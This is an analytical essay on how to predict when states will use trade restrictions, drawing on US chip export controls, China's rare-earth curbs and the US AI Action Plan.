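A state's capabilities explain much about which goods it restricts. The United States has restricted chips because its companies dominate their design, and China has restricted minerals because it dominates their processing. Neither could easily have done the reverse. A planner could have drawn up a fairly good list of possible threats from trade statistics, without reading any strategy documents. But capability doesn't predict when a state will act. China dominated rare earths for years before 2010 and mostly did not use that dominance against its customers.

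Past conduct helps predict when a government will act, because it shows what sort of dispute provokes it. China has tended to cut off supplies during disputes, as it did over a trawler captain in 2010 and tariffs in 2025. Washington had been pressing allies to keep Chinese equipment out of their telephone networks since Trump's first term, so its later demands about AI should not have been a surprise. But this method misses changes of policy. Anyone judging Moscow by its record in Hungary and Czechoslovakia would have expected it to send tanks into Eastern Europe in 1989, which it did not do.

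Domestic interests better explain why a government departs from its declared aims. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and Trump let it sell the H200 while his officials talked of dominance. The November rule's exemption for American companies is easier to explain by who sells cloud services in Southeast Asia than by the Action Plan. But interests conflict, and a planner who knows what Nvidia, Anthropic and the Pentagon each want still has to guess which will prevail.

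Official statements can still help predict conduct when they name specific measures. A promise to dominate AI is compatible with almost any policy, but the Action Plan also said that Washington should sell complete AI systems, draw buyers into an alliance and penalise countries that undercut its controls. Within sixteen months Washington had sold such systems, tried to form the alliance and threatened the penalties. Xi's 2020 remarks about making other countries' supply chains depend on China were as specific and as useful as a warning.
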